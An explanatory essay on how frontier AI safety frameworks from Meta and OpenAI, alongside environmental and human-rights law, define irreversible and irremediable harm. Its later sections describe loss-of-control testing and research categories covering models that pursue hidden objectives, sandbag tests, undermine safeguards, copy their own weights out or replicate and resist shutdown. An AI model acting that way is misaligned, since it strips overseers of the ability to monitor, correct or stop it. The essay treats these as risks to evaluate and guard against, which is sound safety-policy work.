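# How AI laws and frontier safety frameworks define irreversible and irremediable harm

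## What "irreversible" and "irremediable" mean in rules about risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of these abilities could help a person cause grave damage, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into the control systems of a power grid. Several developers have therefore published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that list the severe risks they test their strongest models for and the steps they will take if the tests reveal a problem. Legislators in the European Union and some US states have written related duties into law.

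Developers call the tests capability evaluations. An evaluator might give a model questions about laboratory work, or a simulated company network to break into, and record how far it gets. The developer also sets capability thresholds in advance, which describe levels of ability such as giving a novice real help towards a known biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies safeguards or assesses it further. How people get access to the model also matters. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can download, run and alter a copy. Nobody can recall those copies, which is one reason drafters of AI rules so often single out harm that cannot be undone.

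### Four ideas that drafters run together

A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo the change for the worse, or could do so only at extraordinary cost. It is irremediable if no feasible measure can restore the people affected, or stop the damage once it has begun. A death is both. Losing a house to fire is irreversible but can be remedied, because an insurer who pays for an equivalent house leaves the family roughly where it was. Wrongful imprisonment can be reversible but irremediable. A court can free a man after ten years, but it cannot give him those years back.

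Instantaneous harm happens too fast for anyone to respond, but it may be reversible. An attack on a country's card payments could take effect within seconds and be fully undone by evening, while the loss of a species may take a century and is permanent. Speed still affects remedy, because no one can stop an instantaneous harm partway through.

The size of a harm is a fourth idea, distinct from whether the harm can be reversed. A recession may cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still end in full recovery. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) proposed separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic harm. He argued that regulators should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood later, and that they should take special precautions against the worst case when harm could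 be catastrophic.

### "Irremediable" in human rights, "irreversible" in environmental law

The word "irremediable" has a careful definition in the field of business and human rights. The *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what states and companies should do about abuses connected with business, though they create no new obligations in international law. The severity of an impact depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character", according to the commentary on Principle 14. The UN human rights office explained the phrase in an interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012). Scale is the gravity of the impact, and scope is the number of people it reaches. Irremediability means "any limits on the ability to restore those affected" to a situation at least equivalent to the one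 they were in before. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore people to that situation.

The phrase "any limits" sets a low bar and makes irremediability a matter of degree, since it includes harm that a company can repair in part. According to the guide, an impact can be "severe" because of its scale, scope or irremediability alone, although impacts of greater scale or scope are often harder to remedy. An injury to a single worker that no one can put right may therefore qualify even if its scale and scope are small.

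Delay can also make a harm irremediable. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every impact at once should start with the most severe ones and those that would become irremediable if it waited. In the guide's example, unfairly dismissed workers may have to move away for other jobs if redress takes too long, which makes it harder to reinstate them. A company also may not give a severe risk lower priority merely because it is unlikely, a rule that matters a good deal for rare disasters. Whether the company may legitimately delay depends largely on whether anyone could remedy the harm if it occurred.

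Environmental law used the term "irreversible" before AI rules did. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The principle is narrower than its reputation, because it rules out only one reason for delay, leaves open which measures a state should take, and applies to states "according to their capabilities". Read literally, "serious or irreversible" also covers damage that is permanent but slight.

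Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, showed the problem with that literal reading. Because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can never get those working hours back. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how one describes it, and a narrow enough description makes any act irreversible. Permanence alone is also no reason for alarm, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Sunstein also doubted that a clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible. People can replant forests and restore developed land at a price, so the useful question is often how much it would cost to go back. The definition above allows for this with the words "only at extraordinary cost", but someone must still judge what is extraordinary.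 Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asked whether each is purely descriptive or carries a value judgement.

Sunstein concluded that irreversibility, on one natural reading, is just an aspect of seriousness, because a harm that lasts is worse than one that passes. He thought two other readings gave the idea a distinct meaning. One comes from economics and concerns the value of keeping one's options open. The other comes from ethics and treats a loss as irreversible when the thing lost is unique, so that neither money nor any other good can replace it. He added that a unique thing need not be infinitely valuable, since people make trade-offs over such things all the time.

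Judges have also blurred the difference between harm that can't be remedied and harm that can't be reversed. American courts grant a preliminary injunction, an order that freezes matters until trial, only against "irreparable" harm. In a 1987 case discussed in Sunstein (2017), *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the US Supreme Court declined to presume such harm in every environmental dispute, but remarked that money can seldom make good an environmental injury and that the injury is often permanent or long-lasting, "i.e., irreparable". The Court thus used one word both for harm that money can't remedy and for harm that is hard to reverse. Sunstein's paper allows for the difference by describing irreparable losses as those where nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or where whatever can be done is not enough.

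### What the ability to go back is worth

The economic reading is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. With probability 0.9 the release does good worth 10 units, and with probability 0.1 it leads to a loss of 50. If the developer cannot withdraw the model, the expected value of releasing it is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4.

Now suppose that the developer can withdraw the model, and that in the bad case it does so after a loss of only 5. The expected value becomes

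0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5.

The potential disaster is equally large and equally likely in both cases. The difference of 4.5 is the value of being able to withdraw, which equals the 0.1 probability of the bad case times the 45 units of loss that withdrawal prevents.

That value can determine whether releasing is worthwhile at all. If the probability of the bad case is 0.2, the release that cannot be withdrawn is worth −2 and the one that can is worth 7. The release that cannot be withdrawn is worthwhile only if that probability is below one in six, while the other remains worthwhile up to two in three.

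Irreversibility also raises the value of learning more before acting. If a test could reveal for certain whether the release will go well, a developer who ran it would release only in the good case, which gives an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9 before the cost of the test. With the original probabilities, the test is worth up to 5 units if the release is final and only half a unit if it is not. A 1974 paper by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher uses the same logic, as Sunstein retells it. In their example, an authority must choose between preserving a virgin redwood forest and opening it to clear-cutting, without yet knowing the full costs and benefits. Since felling the forest is effectively final, they argued, the authority should count the loss of its options as a cost of felling. Fisher later named three conditions, all of which the argument requires: uncertainty about costs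 and benefits, some prospect that time will reduce it, and at least one choice that cannot be taken back.

The figure of 8.5 assumes that the developer notices the harm in time, which drafters of AI rules often cannot take for granted. If the developer notices in time only half the time, the value of the release falls to 6.25. If the harm is instantaneous, the developer always learns too late, the loss is 50 whenever harm occurs, and the value drops back to 4 even though the company can still switch the model off. Speed and permanence are different, but they can reduce the value of a release by the same amount, which may be why drafters so often name them together.

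Sunstein himself raises a serious objection to relying on this argument, which is that irreversible losses can lie on every side. Measures against climate change may push a country towards nuclear power, which has its own lasting dangers, and money spent on new equipment cannot be recovered. Withholding an AI model can also cause irreversible losses. If the model would have sped up the search for a drug, the deaths of patients during the delay are as irremediable as deaths caused by misuse. So even when a release is irreversible, deciding whether to make it requires comparing the likelihood and size of the losses on both sides. Flexibility is also not always worth having. Sunstein gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, and points out that people sometimes pay to give up their freedom to choose because they distrust their later selves. A developer does something similar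 when it fixes a capability threshold in advance.

### Three kinds of irreversible harm

Applied to AI, the word "irreversible" can cover three different things. One is physical loss, meaning deaths, injuries and destroyed property or infrastructure. If a terrorist group uses a model's advice to make and release a pathogen that kills thousands of people, nothing can reverse those deaths. Some other physical losses can be reversed. A destroyed power station, for example, can be rebuilt with enough money and several years of work.

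Diffusion is the spread of model weights, dangerous knowledge or tools beyond the point where anyone can recall them. For example, a developer might publish a model's weights and learn a month later that users can remove its safeguards and obtain instructions for a nerve agent. Taking the file down does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. No one may have been injured yet, and perhaps no one ever will be, but the developer can no longer prevent such an injury.

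Entrenchment is a lasting shift of power or control that removes the means of correcting it. A government might use AI surveillance to find every opposition organiser before a protest forms, and then cancel elections. Citizens would no longer have the courts, press or assemblies through which they could restore them. Sunstein describes a milder form, citing an opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, argued that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once they have built it. In both cases, a decision can become final in practice while it is still physically possible to reverse.

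Sunstein wrote about forests and the climate, but his two readings also fit these cases fairly well. Deaths fit the ethical reading because what is lost has no substitute, while diffusion and entrenchment fit the economic one because their main effect is to destroy options. A drafter who considers only deaths and physical destruction will therefore tend to leave out the cases for which the option-value argument is strongest.

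### Four jobs for one word

Drafters also use the word for different purposes, and the purpose often matters more than the definition. Some use it as a selection criterion, a condition that a risk must meet for the rule to cover it at all. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses "irremediable" this way. When the word is combined with another criterion, its effect depends on whether the two are joined by "or" or "and". The Rio wording, "serious or irreversible", covers more threats than "serious" alone would, while "serious and irreversible" would cover fewer.

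When the word is a severity factor, as in the United Nations' Principle 14, it gives a covered risk more weight but doesn't decide whether the rule covers it. When it is a reporting trigger, as "irreversible" is in EU law, a developer must report an event that has happened. An older, related rule in the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed project would involve before the project goes ahead. Finally, a drafter can put the word in a preamble to justify the rule, where no duty depends on it.

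Suppose attackers use a model to cut power to a region of five million people for two weeks, but nobody dies and engineers restore the whole grid. Under a rule that covers only irreversible harm, a developer need not consider such an attack. Under a rule that treats irreversibility as one severity factor among several, the developer must consider it, and the number of people affected may be enough to rank it among the most severe risks. A reporting duty limited to irreversible disruption would not require the developer to report the attack. If the word "irreversible" appears only in a rule's preamble, the treatment of the blackout would depend entirely on the rest of the rule.

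## Meta's framework and the first "instantaneous or irremediable" test

Meta made irremediability a condition of coverage in its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, and OpenAI adopted the criterion soon afterwards. Meta had more reason than most developers to think about irreversible harm because it had been publishing the weights of its Llama models since February 2023, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). It published the framework in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies, which it had signed in May 2024.

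### How an outcome gets onto the list

Under Meta's framework (2025), the company's staff and outside experts name a catastrophic outcome they want to prevent, describe threat scenarios that could cause it, and list the abilities a model would need to make each scenario work. Evaluators then test the model for those abilities. One such outcome is the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, a small cell learns enough to carry out complex laboratory work. The abilities to test for include graduate-level biology and summarising technical material for a non-expert.

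Meta's reason for working in this order is that capabilities change quickly while the outcomes worth preventing tend to stay the same. The 2025 list has six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. To get onto it, an outcome must meet all four of these criteria:

- Plausible: Meta must be able to trace "a causal pathway" to the outcome and describe at least one "simulatable" threat scenario on the way there.
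- Catastrophic: it would have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects".
- Net new: it "cannot currently be realized as described", meaning at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, "with existing tools and resources".
- Instantaneous or irremediable: "once realized, its catastrophic impacts are immediately felt", or else they are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

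### What "irremediable" qualifies

Under the definition, whether an outcome is irremediable depends on its impacts. In the weapons example, the outcome is that small groups can now make the weapons, and the impacts are the deaths in later attacks. The outcome is irremediable if nobody can feasibly prevent those deaths once the groups have that ability, so an outcome can qualify before anyone has been hurt.

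This is not quite the meaning that the UN human rights office gives the word. Its guide is concerned with whether the people affected can be restored to their earlier position. Meta's word "inevitable" points instead to whether anyone can still head the damage off. Suppose attackers release a nerve agent, and doctors have enough antidote to save nearly everyone but cannot prevent lasting nerve damage. In the UN's sense the harm is irremediable. Under Meta's definition it may not be, because doctors had a feasible way to avert the mass deaths. (It would still qualify as instantaneous.)

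Since Meta joins the two adjectives with "or", an outcome fails the criterion only if its impacts are both gradual and remediable. A cyberattack that blacks out a region for two weeks would meet the criterion because its impacts are instantaneous, even if engineers restored everything. Whether it would also count as catastrophic depends on how one reads "potentially irreversible", which Meta does not define. If the phrase means that some permanent harm must be a real possibility, a blackout that is sure to be repaired would not count. If it means only that someone might have died, nearly every large attack would count.

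Widespread economic damage from "long form" fraud, one of the outcomes on Meta's list, fits the criterion badly. An example is pig butchering, in which a fraudster spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust. The losses build up slowly, and banks or courts can return some of the money. Meta could reply that stolen funds are usually never recovered, but by that reasoning most large economic losses would be irremediable. Meta does not explain in the list how each outcome meets each criterion, so it is hard to tell how strictly it applied this one.

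### The criterion in the 2026 version

The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026. It keeps the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion word for word, along with the phrase "potentially irreversible" in the definition of catastrophic. Meta added a note underneath explaining that some catastrophic harms may not satisfy all four criteria, for instance because "they may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". Meta calls these harms serious and leaves them to safety processes outside the framework.

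The note is stricter than the criterion above it. A gradual harm that nobody can remedy meets the criterion, and so does an instantaneous harm that can be partly repaired. Taken literally, the note would exclude both, in effect changing "or" to "and". Meta gives no example to show which reading it uses. The phrase "partially remediable" also sets a much higher bar than the UN guide's "any limits".

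### Loss of control, and the outcomes that wait for research

The 2026 version adds loss of control to the two existing risk areas. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) explains that as models become more advanced, the company wants to see how they perform with greater autonomy and whether the controls on them work.

Meta builds irremediability into its definition of the new area, loss of control, as a situation in which humans "lose—and cannot feasibly regain" the ability to direct, change, contain or switch off AI systems that could have large effects on the world. Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would "eventually materialize", but does not list the disasters that would follow or say when they would come. Harm that arrives eventually is not "immediately felt", so loss of control has to meet the test by being irremediable. Loss of control is also the closest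 Meta comes to covering entrenchment, although control passes to AI systems rather than to a government or a company.

Meta tests for two outcomes, losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation. Both are less final than the definition requires, because a company could recover from either, for instance by halting releases until it had built better tests. Meta chose them because many routes to loss of control involve these failures and because it can measure them. That seems a sensible way to prevent something permanent, since a test for the permanent state itself would come too late, but it means the two outcomes don't strictly meet the criterion for inclusion.

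Evaluators begin with fairly simple checks, such as whether a model can reliably finish software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or pursue a side task without doing its main job any worse. A model that passes any of them goes on to harder tests. The first model Meta assessed this way was Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated its loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", partly because the model struggled to pursue a hidden objective without doing worse at its main task. However, it scored 47.7 for misaligned behaviour as an agent, close to the 50% that the framework gives as an illustrative ceiling for models that have passed the simple checks.

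Meta also describes "emerging" outcomes, which may present catastrophic risk but which it thinks nobody can yet evaluate well enough:

- Nuclear and radiological weapons. Meta regards access to materials as the main obstacle here, so expert information from a model would matter less.
- Physical autonomy, meaning large-scale death, injury or property damage from machines under AI control, such as swarms of commercial drones. Meta suggests that it might first check whether a model can land a simulated drone on a particular piece of furniture.
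- Loss of human oversight capacity, in which people come to rely on AI until they can no longer step in effectively. Meta notes that this erosion "can be gradual".
- Loss of the ability to contain AI, for example when a system copies its own weights out of the company or replicates itself.

The last two are the closest matches in the document to entrenchment and diffusion. Both would be very hard to remedy once they had happened, but the demand for scenarios that can be simulated and measured holds them back. An irreversible harm that is difficult to simulate is therefore tested later than one that fits a laboratory exercise or a hacking challenge.

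### From "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute"

Meta uses three risk thresholds, not the list of outcomes, to decide when a model is too dangerous. In 2026, it changed the wording of the thresholds and their consequences.

| Threshold | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment: stop development | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
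| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario but does not enable it: do not release | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (from 2026, "moderate or lower") | No significant uplift: release | The model could not substantially contribute: deploy |

One objection to Meta's 2025 standard for stopping development was that almost nothing would meet it. Meta defined a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" and reserved the critical level for cases where the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies have equally capable models, an attacker could use either one, so neither is necessary and neither is critical. A company could also avoid the threshold by narrowing the "proposed deployment context", or by pointing to safeguards so heavy that they would make the model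 nearly useless. The cyber outcomes also looked demanding, since one required the automated compromise of a large corporate network with best-practice protection, and many real organisations are far easier to break into.

The objection is weaker against the 2025 release rule. Under that rule, Meta already could not release a model that gave "significant uplift" until it had reduced the risk, whether or not the model was unique.

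Meta now defines "substantially contribute" to mean that the model is "a material factor" in an outcome. This resolves the point about rival models, because two equally capable models can both be material factors. Meta also lowered the threshold for network attacks, which now cover environments with security typical of their kind. But all three cyber outcomes now mention large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, whereas in 2025 the break-in alone was the outcome.

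"Uniquely enable" remains one of the two routes to the critical level, though without the sentence about "this particular model". The consequence also sounds softer, with "Develop with Mitigations" replacing "Stop", but the practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest because in 2025 Meta could already resume development once it had found adequate mitigations. Meta still decides for itself when the remaining risk is acceptable. Its illustrative standard for biological weapons is that a model refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% of the time under typical adversarial attacks, so a model could meet the standard even if up to 60% of those attacks succeeded.

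Both versions of Meta's framework define uplift studies as a comparison with people who already have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models", so a new model that is no more dangerous than those in circulation would show little uplift. In 2026 Meta changed the "net new" criterion to leave general-purpose AI out of the comparison, but it kept the old definition of uplift studies. This problem is worse for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them. Each one that helps with weapons permanently raises the baseline and makes the next release look safer.

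### Open release as a setting

Neither version treats open release as irreversible in itself. In 2025 Meta discussed it mainly as a benefit, under the heading of transparency, and wrote that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem". Meta considered the planned form of release in its risk assessment only because it "informs the type of pre-release evaluation".

Meta dropped that declaration in 2026 and described its testing in more detail. It now distinguishes a closed release, for models "released widely in Meta products" without open weights, from an open release, which means "releasing weights externally for open research and/or development". For closed models, testers assume attackers can only send prompts. For open-weight models, they also consider "adversaries capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Meta says it will train a model further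 in dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to try to "upper bound" what the model could do once others have it.

That is a real precaution, and it comes before Meta publishes the weights, which cannot be undone. But Meta must reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" whether it keeps the model on its own servers or publishes it. Since the company could correct a mistaken estimate only for the closed model, the option-value argument would call for a larger margin of safety in the open case. Meta says it "may" raise its refusal standard where the deployment context increases the risk, which would allow for a larger margin, but it does not commit to this. In favor of publishing weights, Meta argues that outside researchers can inspect the model and find faults that the company missed.

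The framework's structure helps explain the gap. Its four criteria apply to outcomes, and publishing weights is an act by Meta. The list can therefore include the spread of weapons to unskilled people, but the release that might cause it appears only as a condition of the test.

Meta promises to update a model's preparedness report promptly when circumstances materially alter its earlier risk assessment. One of its examples is a model "transitioning from a closed deployment to an open release", which it describes as deploying a model with "more affordances". A report is due "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not guarantee that outsiders can read it before the weights are public.

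Muse Spark has since made that transition. It began as a closed model in April 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Meta judged that the model reached the high threshold for chemical and biological risk without safeguards. It judged that refusals, systems to detect persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring for potential threat actors brought the risk down to "moderate or lower" for use within the Meta AI assistant. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule out that the model also reached the high threshold for cybersecurity before safeguards.

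On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a later version (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026), which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model can run on two desktop computers. Meta has no accounts to monitor or close when people run it this way. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) relays a SiliconANGLE report that Meta gave the model extra safety training for use outside its own services. Of the three safeguards, only refusals remain when someone downloads the weights, and users can try to train them away.

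Meta is more cautious in practice than its framework requires. It has kept its stronger Muse Wonder model closed, and its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said that it generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reported. Meta can change this approach at any time, and it has refused to sign the EU's code of practice for such models.

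## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI adopted the phrase "instantaneous or irremediable" in April 2025, two months after Meta, to name the last of five criteria in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed the criteria. But Meta applied its criteria to particular outcomes, such as the spread of known chemical weapons to unskilled people, while OpenAI applies them to whole areas of capability. A single judgement about an area such as persuasion can therefore decide whether OpenAI tests its strongest models for it.

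An area that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI measures at every covered deployment. Covered deployments include each frontier model it plans to release, powerful agents that only its staff use, and significant changes such as publishing a model's weights. Each category has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented route to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the results and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board itself can reverse it.

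### The five criteria

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify "a causal pathway" to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area would lead to severe harm.
- Net new: as in Meta's test, nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale or cost. OpenAI leaves frontier AI out of the comparison and suggests the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.
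- Instantaneous or irremediable: OpenAI uses Meta's definition with "severe harms" in place of "catastrophic impacts", so the harms must be felt at once or be "inevitable" because no feasible measure would remedy them.

In a footnote, OpenAI defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other policies address lesser harms. The definition is based only on the size of the harm and omits Meta's phrase "potentially irreversible", so whether a harm can be put right matters only under the fifth criterion.

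Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, dangerous models that are already available do not make the next one count as less new, though they could under Meta's original test.

### Four imagined harms

The fifth criterion has two halves joined by "or", which gives four possible combinations. The harms below are invented to fit them.

| Imagined harm | Felt at once? | Beyond remedy? | Fifth criterion | Other criteria |
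|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers release a nerve agent in an underground railway and kill 3,000 people | Yes | Yes | Met | Severe |
| Ransomware locks the computers of thousands of firms, and engineers restore everything from backups within a month | Yes | No | Met | Severe only if losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Over ten years, a ruling party uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to vote out | No | Yes | Met | Doubtful on both "severe" and "measurable" |
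| Over ten years, AI-assisted fraud takes $300 billion from households, which banks and police could stop and refund | No | No | Not met | Severe |

Only the fraud fails the test. The ransomware attack counts because its effects are immediate, even though every firm gets its files back. Press coverage has sometimes left out immediacy. The Decoder listed the five criteria as "plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible", which would exclude the ransomware attack and much of what OpenAI tests for in cybersecurity.

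There is a reasonable case for leaving out slow, repairable harms, because people can notice them, argue about them and correct them through means such as courts and regulators, a chance no one gets with a nerve agent. But a remedy that is "feasible" may never be carried out. Banks could refund the victims of the fraud in its first year. If no one acts, by the tenth year the thieves may have spent the money and many of the victims may have died, so a harm that was remediable when OpenAI classified it would have become irremediable. OpenAI also leaves open who must find the remedy feasible, and at what cost.

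The ruling party is the harder case. It clearly meets the fifth criterion, because citizens can no longer remove it. But OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and a party can end free elections without killing or gravely injuring many people. If it did so permanently in a country of 50 million people, without killing anyone, the footnote would not count the loss of the elections toward severity. A ransomware attack that cost $200 billion would count as severe even if every firm was working normally a year later.

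OpenAI could cover the ruling party indirectly by estimating how many people a government that nobody can remove would eventually kill, or how much poorer it would make the country. It would then need a credible account of how a model's ability to analyse surveillance data could lead to several thousand deaths, and evaluations that track how likely that is. An evaluator can test whether a model finds dissidents in a pile of messages, but it is much harder to work out from the score how likely a country is to lose its elections.

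OpenAI's definition of severe harm therefore probably does more than the word "irremediable" to exclude entrenchment. If OpenAI deleted the fifth criterion, the fraud would qualify, but the ruling party's entrenchment still would not. If it added the lasting loss of free elections to its definition of severe harm, the entrenchment would fail only the "measurable" criterion, a problem that further research might solve.

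In OpenAI's defence, people with different politics can count deaths and dollars in the same way. A company that tracked "concentration of power" would have to decide which governments and firms have too much power, and many people would not trust OpenAI to do that. This is a good reason for a company to be wary of the category, but it has no bearing on how bad the harm would be.

### What came in, and how

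The first edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a beta from December 2023, had no such list of criteria. A footnote defined catastrophic risk as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, or severe harm to or the death of many individuals, and expressly included existential risk. Writers on the subject often use that term for a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as for extinction, so the beta's wording gave some basis for including permanent tyranny. Version 2's definition keeps the dollar figure, replaces "many individuals" with thousands, and no longer mentions existential risk.

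In the revision, OpenAI also dropped its "low" and "medium" risk ratings. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously said that it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. Fortune reported that several experts praised the clearer categories and the stronger emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

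Three areas became Tracked Categories in version 2, and each meets the fifth criterion in a different way. Biological and chemical weapons meet it because deaths are permanent. OpenAI also says that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions, with "few available societal safeguards". In saying this, OpenAI comes close to claiming that nobody could stop the deaths once the agent was spreading. Cyberattacks qualify mainly because their effects are immediate.

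OpenAI itself applies the word "irremediable" only to AI self-improvement, which it calls a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk". Self-improvement here means the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research. OpenAI's concern is that AI capabilities could accelerate quickly and in ways that are hard to track, with severe and hard-to-predict consequences. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be progress equal to the step from o1 to o3, two earlier OpenAI models, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace held for several months.

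An acceleration that lasts for months is not instantaneous, so self-improvement can qualify only as irremediable. OpenAI argues that its oversight might no longer be able to identify and mitigate new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system itself. The loss would be the ability to correct mistakes, much the same as in the case of the ruling party. This shows that the fifth criterion can cover this kind of harm when OpenAI wants it to.

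OpenAI applied its criteria generously to self-improvement. The definition requires that severe harms be "inevitable", but self-improvement is only "potentially" irremediable, since a company that noticed the acceleration in time could stop training. OpenAI also gives no estimate of deaths or dollars. It could reply that faster AI research makes every other danger arrive sooner, including biological weapons, and that this is a plausible route to thousands of deaths. That is a fair argument, but a similar one would apply to other capabilities that weaken people's ability to respond to danger.

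### What waited, and what left

Five other areas became Research Categories, where OpenAI says it is still developing threat models and ways of measuring the capability. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, even though few harms are as sudden or as permanent as a nuclear explosion. OpenAI explains that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified, fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These reasons concern how plausible the danger is and whether OpenAI can measure it. OpenAI also says its analysis suggests that nuclear risks are likely to be far more severe than radiological ones, and it has prioritised research on the nuclear risks.

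Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability of a model to survive, copy itself, resist being shut down and acquire the resources to keep going, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. The harm from a system that did this would be close to irremediable by definition, because the system would have defeated the most obvious remedy, which is shutting it down. OpenAI split this capability and self-improvement off from an older category called Model Autonomy, and said that the threat models for autonomous replication and adaptation were not yet "sufficiently mature" for tracking. If the capability develops, OpenAI plans to make it a Tracked Category.

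The remaining Research Categories are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards. OpenAI says some research areas do not cause direct risk themselves but could weaken the safeguards it relies on elsewhere. This seems a sensible reason to study them, but other harms are often remediable because people can monitor and correct the model. A model that hides its abilities could make a remediable harm irremediable, and no criterion in version 2 accounts for this.

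Persuasion was a risk category in the beta, but version 2 does not list it, even as a research category. OpenAI explains that its framework focuses on risks "meeting a specific definition of severe harms" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It does not say which criterion they fail. The reference to severe harms, which points to the footnote on deaths and economic damage, suggests that it is the third, severity.

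The other four criteria are less convincing grounds for removing persuasion. Mass persuasion could plausibly lead to severe harm, for instance by inciting ethnic violence. OpenAI had included persuasion in a framework built around evaluations, so it presumably thought it could measure something relevant. Propaganda is old, but a model that tailors it to millions of people at almost no cost could be "net new", since that criterion allows for differences in scale and cost. It is less clear whether persuasion meets the fifth criterion. A correction can undo a false rumour, but a manipulated election may put people in office who then change the rules, and there may be no feasible way to reverse that.

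OpenAI also argued that many persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state laws on labelling AI-generated content. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement, likewise assigned persuasion to these policies. They may well be the better tools for everyday misuse, but the need for action by society doesn't set persuasion apart from biological weapons. OpenAI promises to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness against biological weapons, and it still tests its models for that risk. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

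### Once an area is tracked

OpenAI uses the fifth criterion only to help decide whether to track an area. It sets thresholds by what a model can do, and its standard for safeguards is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That standard doesn't require a larger margin for irremediable harms than for merely sudden ones.

OpenAI's safeguards include usage monitoring, meant to catch malicious users before they have done harm on "an unacceptable scale". If the harm would be instantaneous, monitoring has to catch them while they are still preparing. This is feasible for a biological weapon, which takes a group months to make and probably many conversations with the model. It is much harder for a cyberattack that an agent can plan and carry out in an afternoon.

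OpenAI treats publishing a model's weights, which would end usage monitoring, as a change that can call for a new assessment. It says testers should then try training the model further, as an attacker would. Like Meta, it applies the same safety standard to releases it can withdraw and releases it can't.

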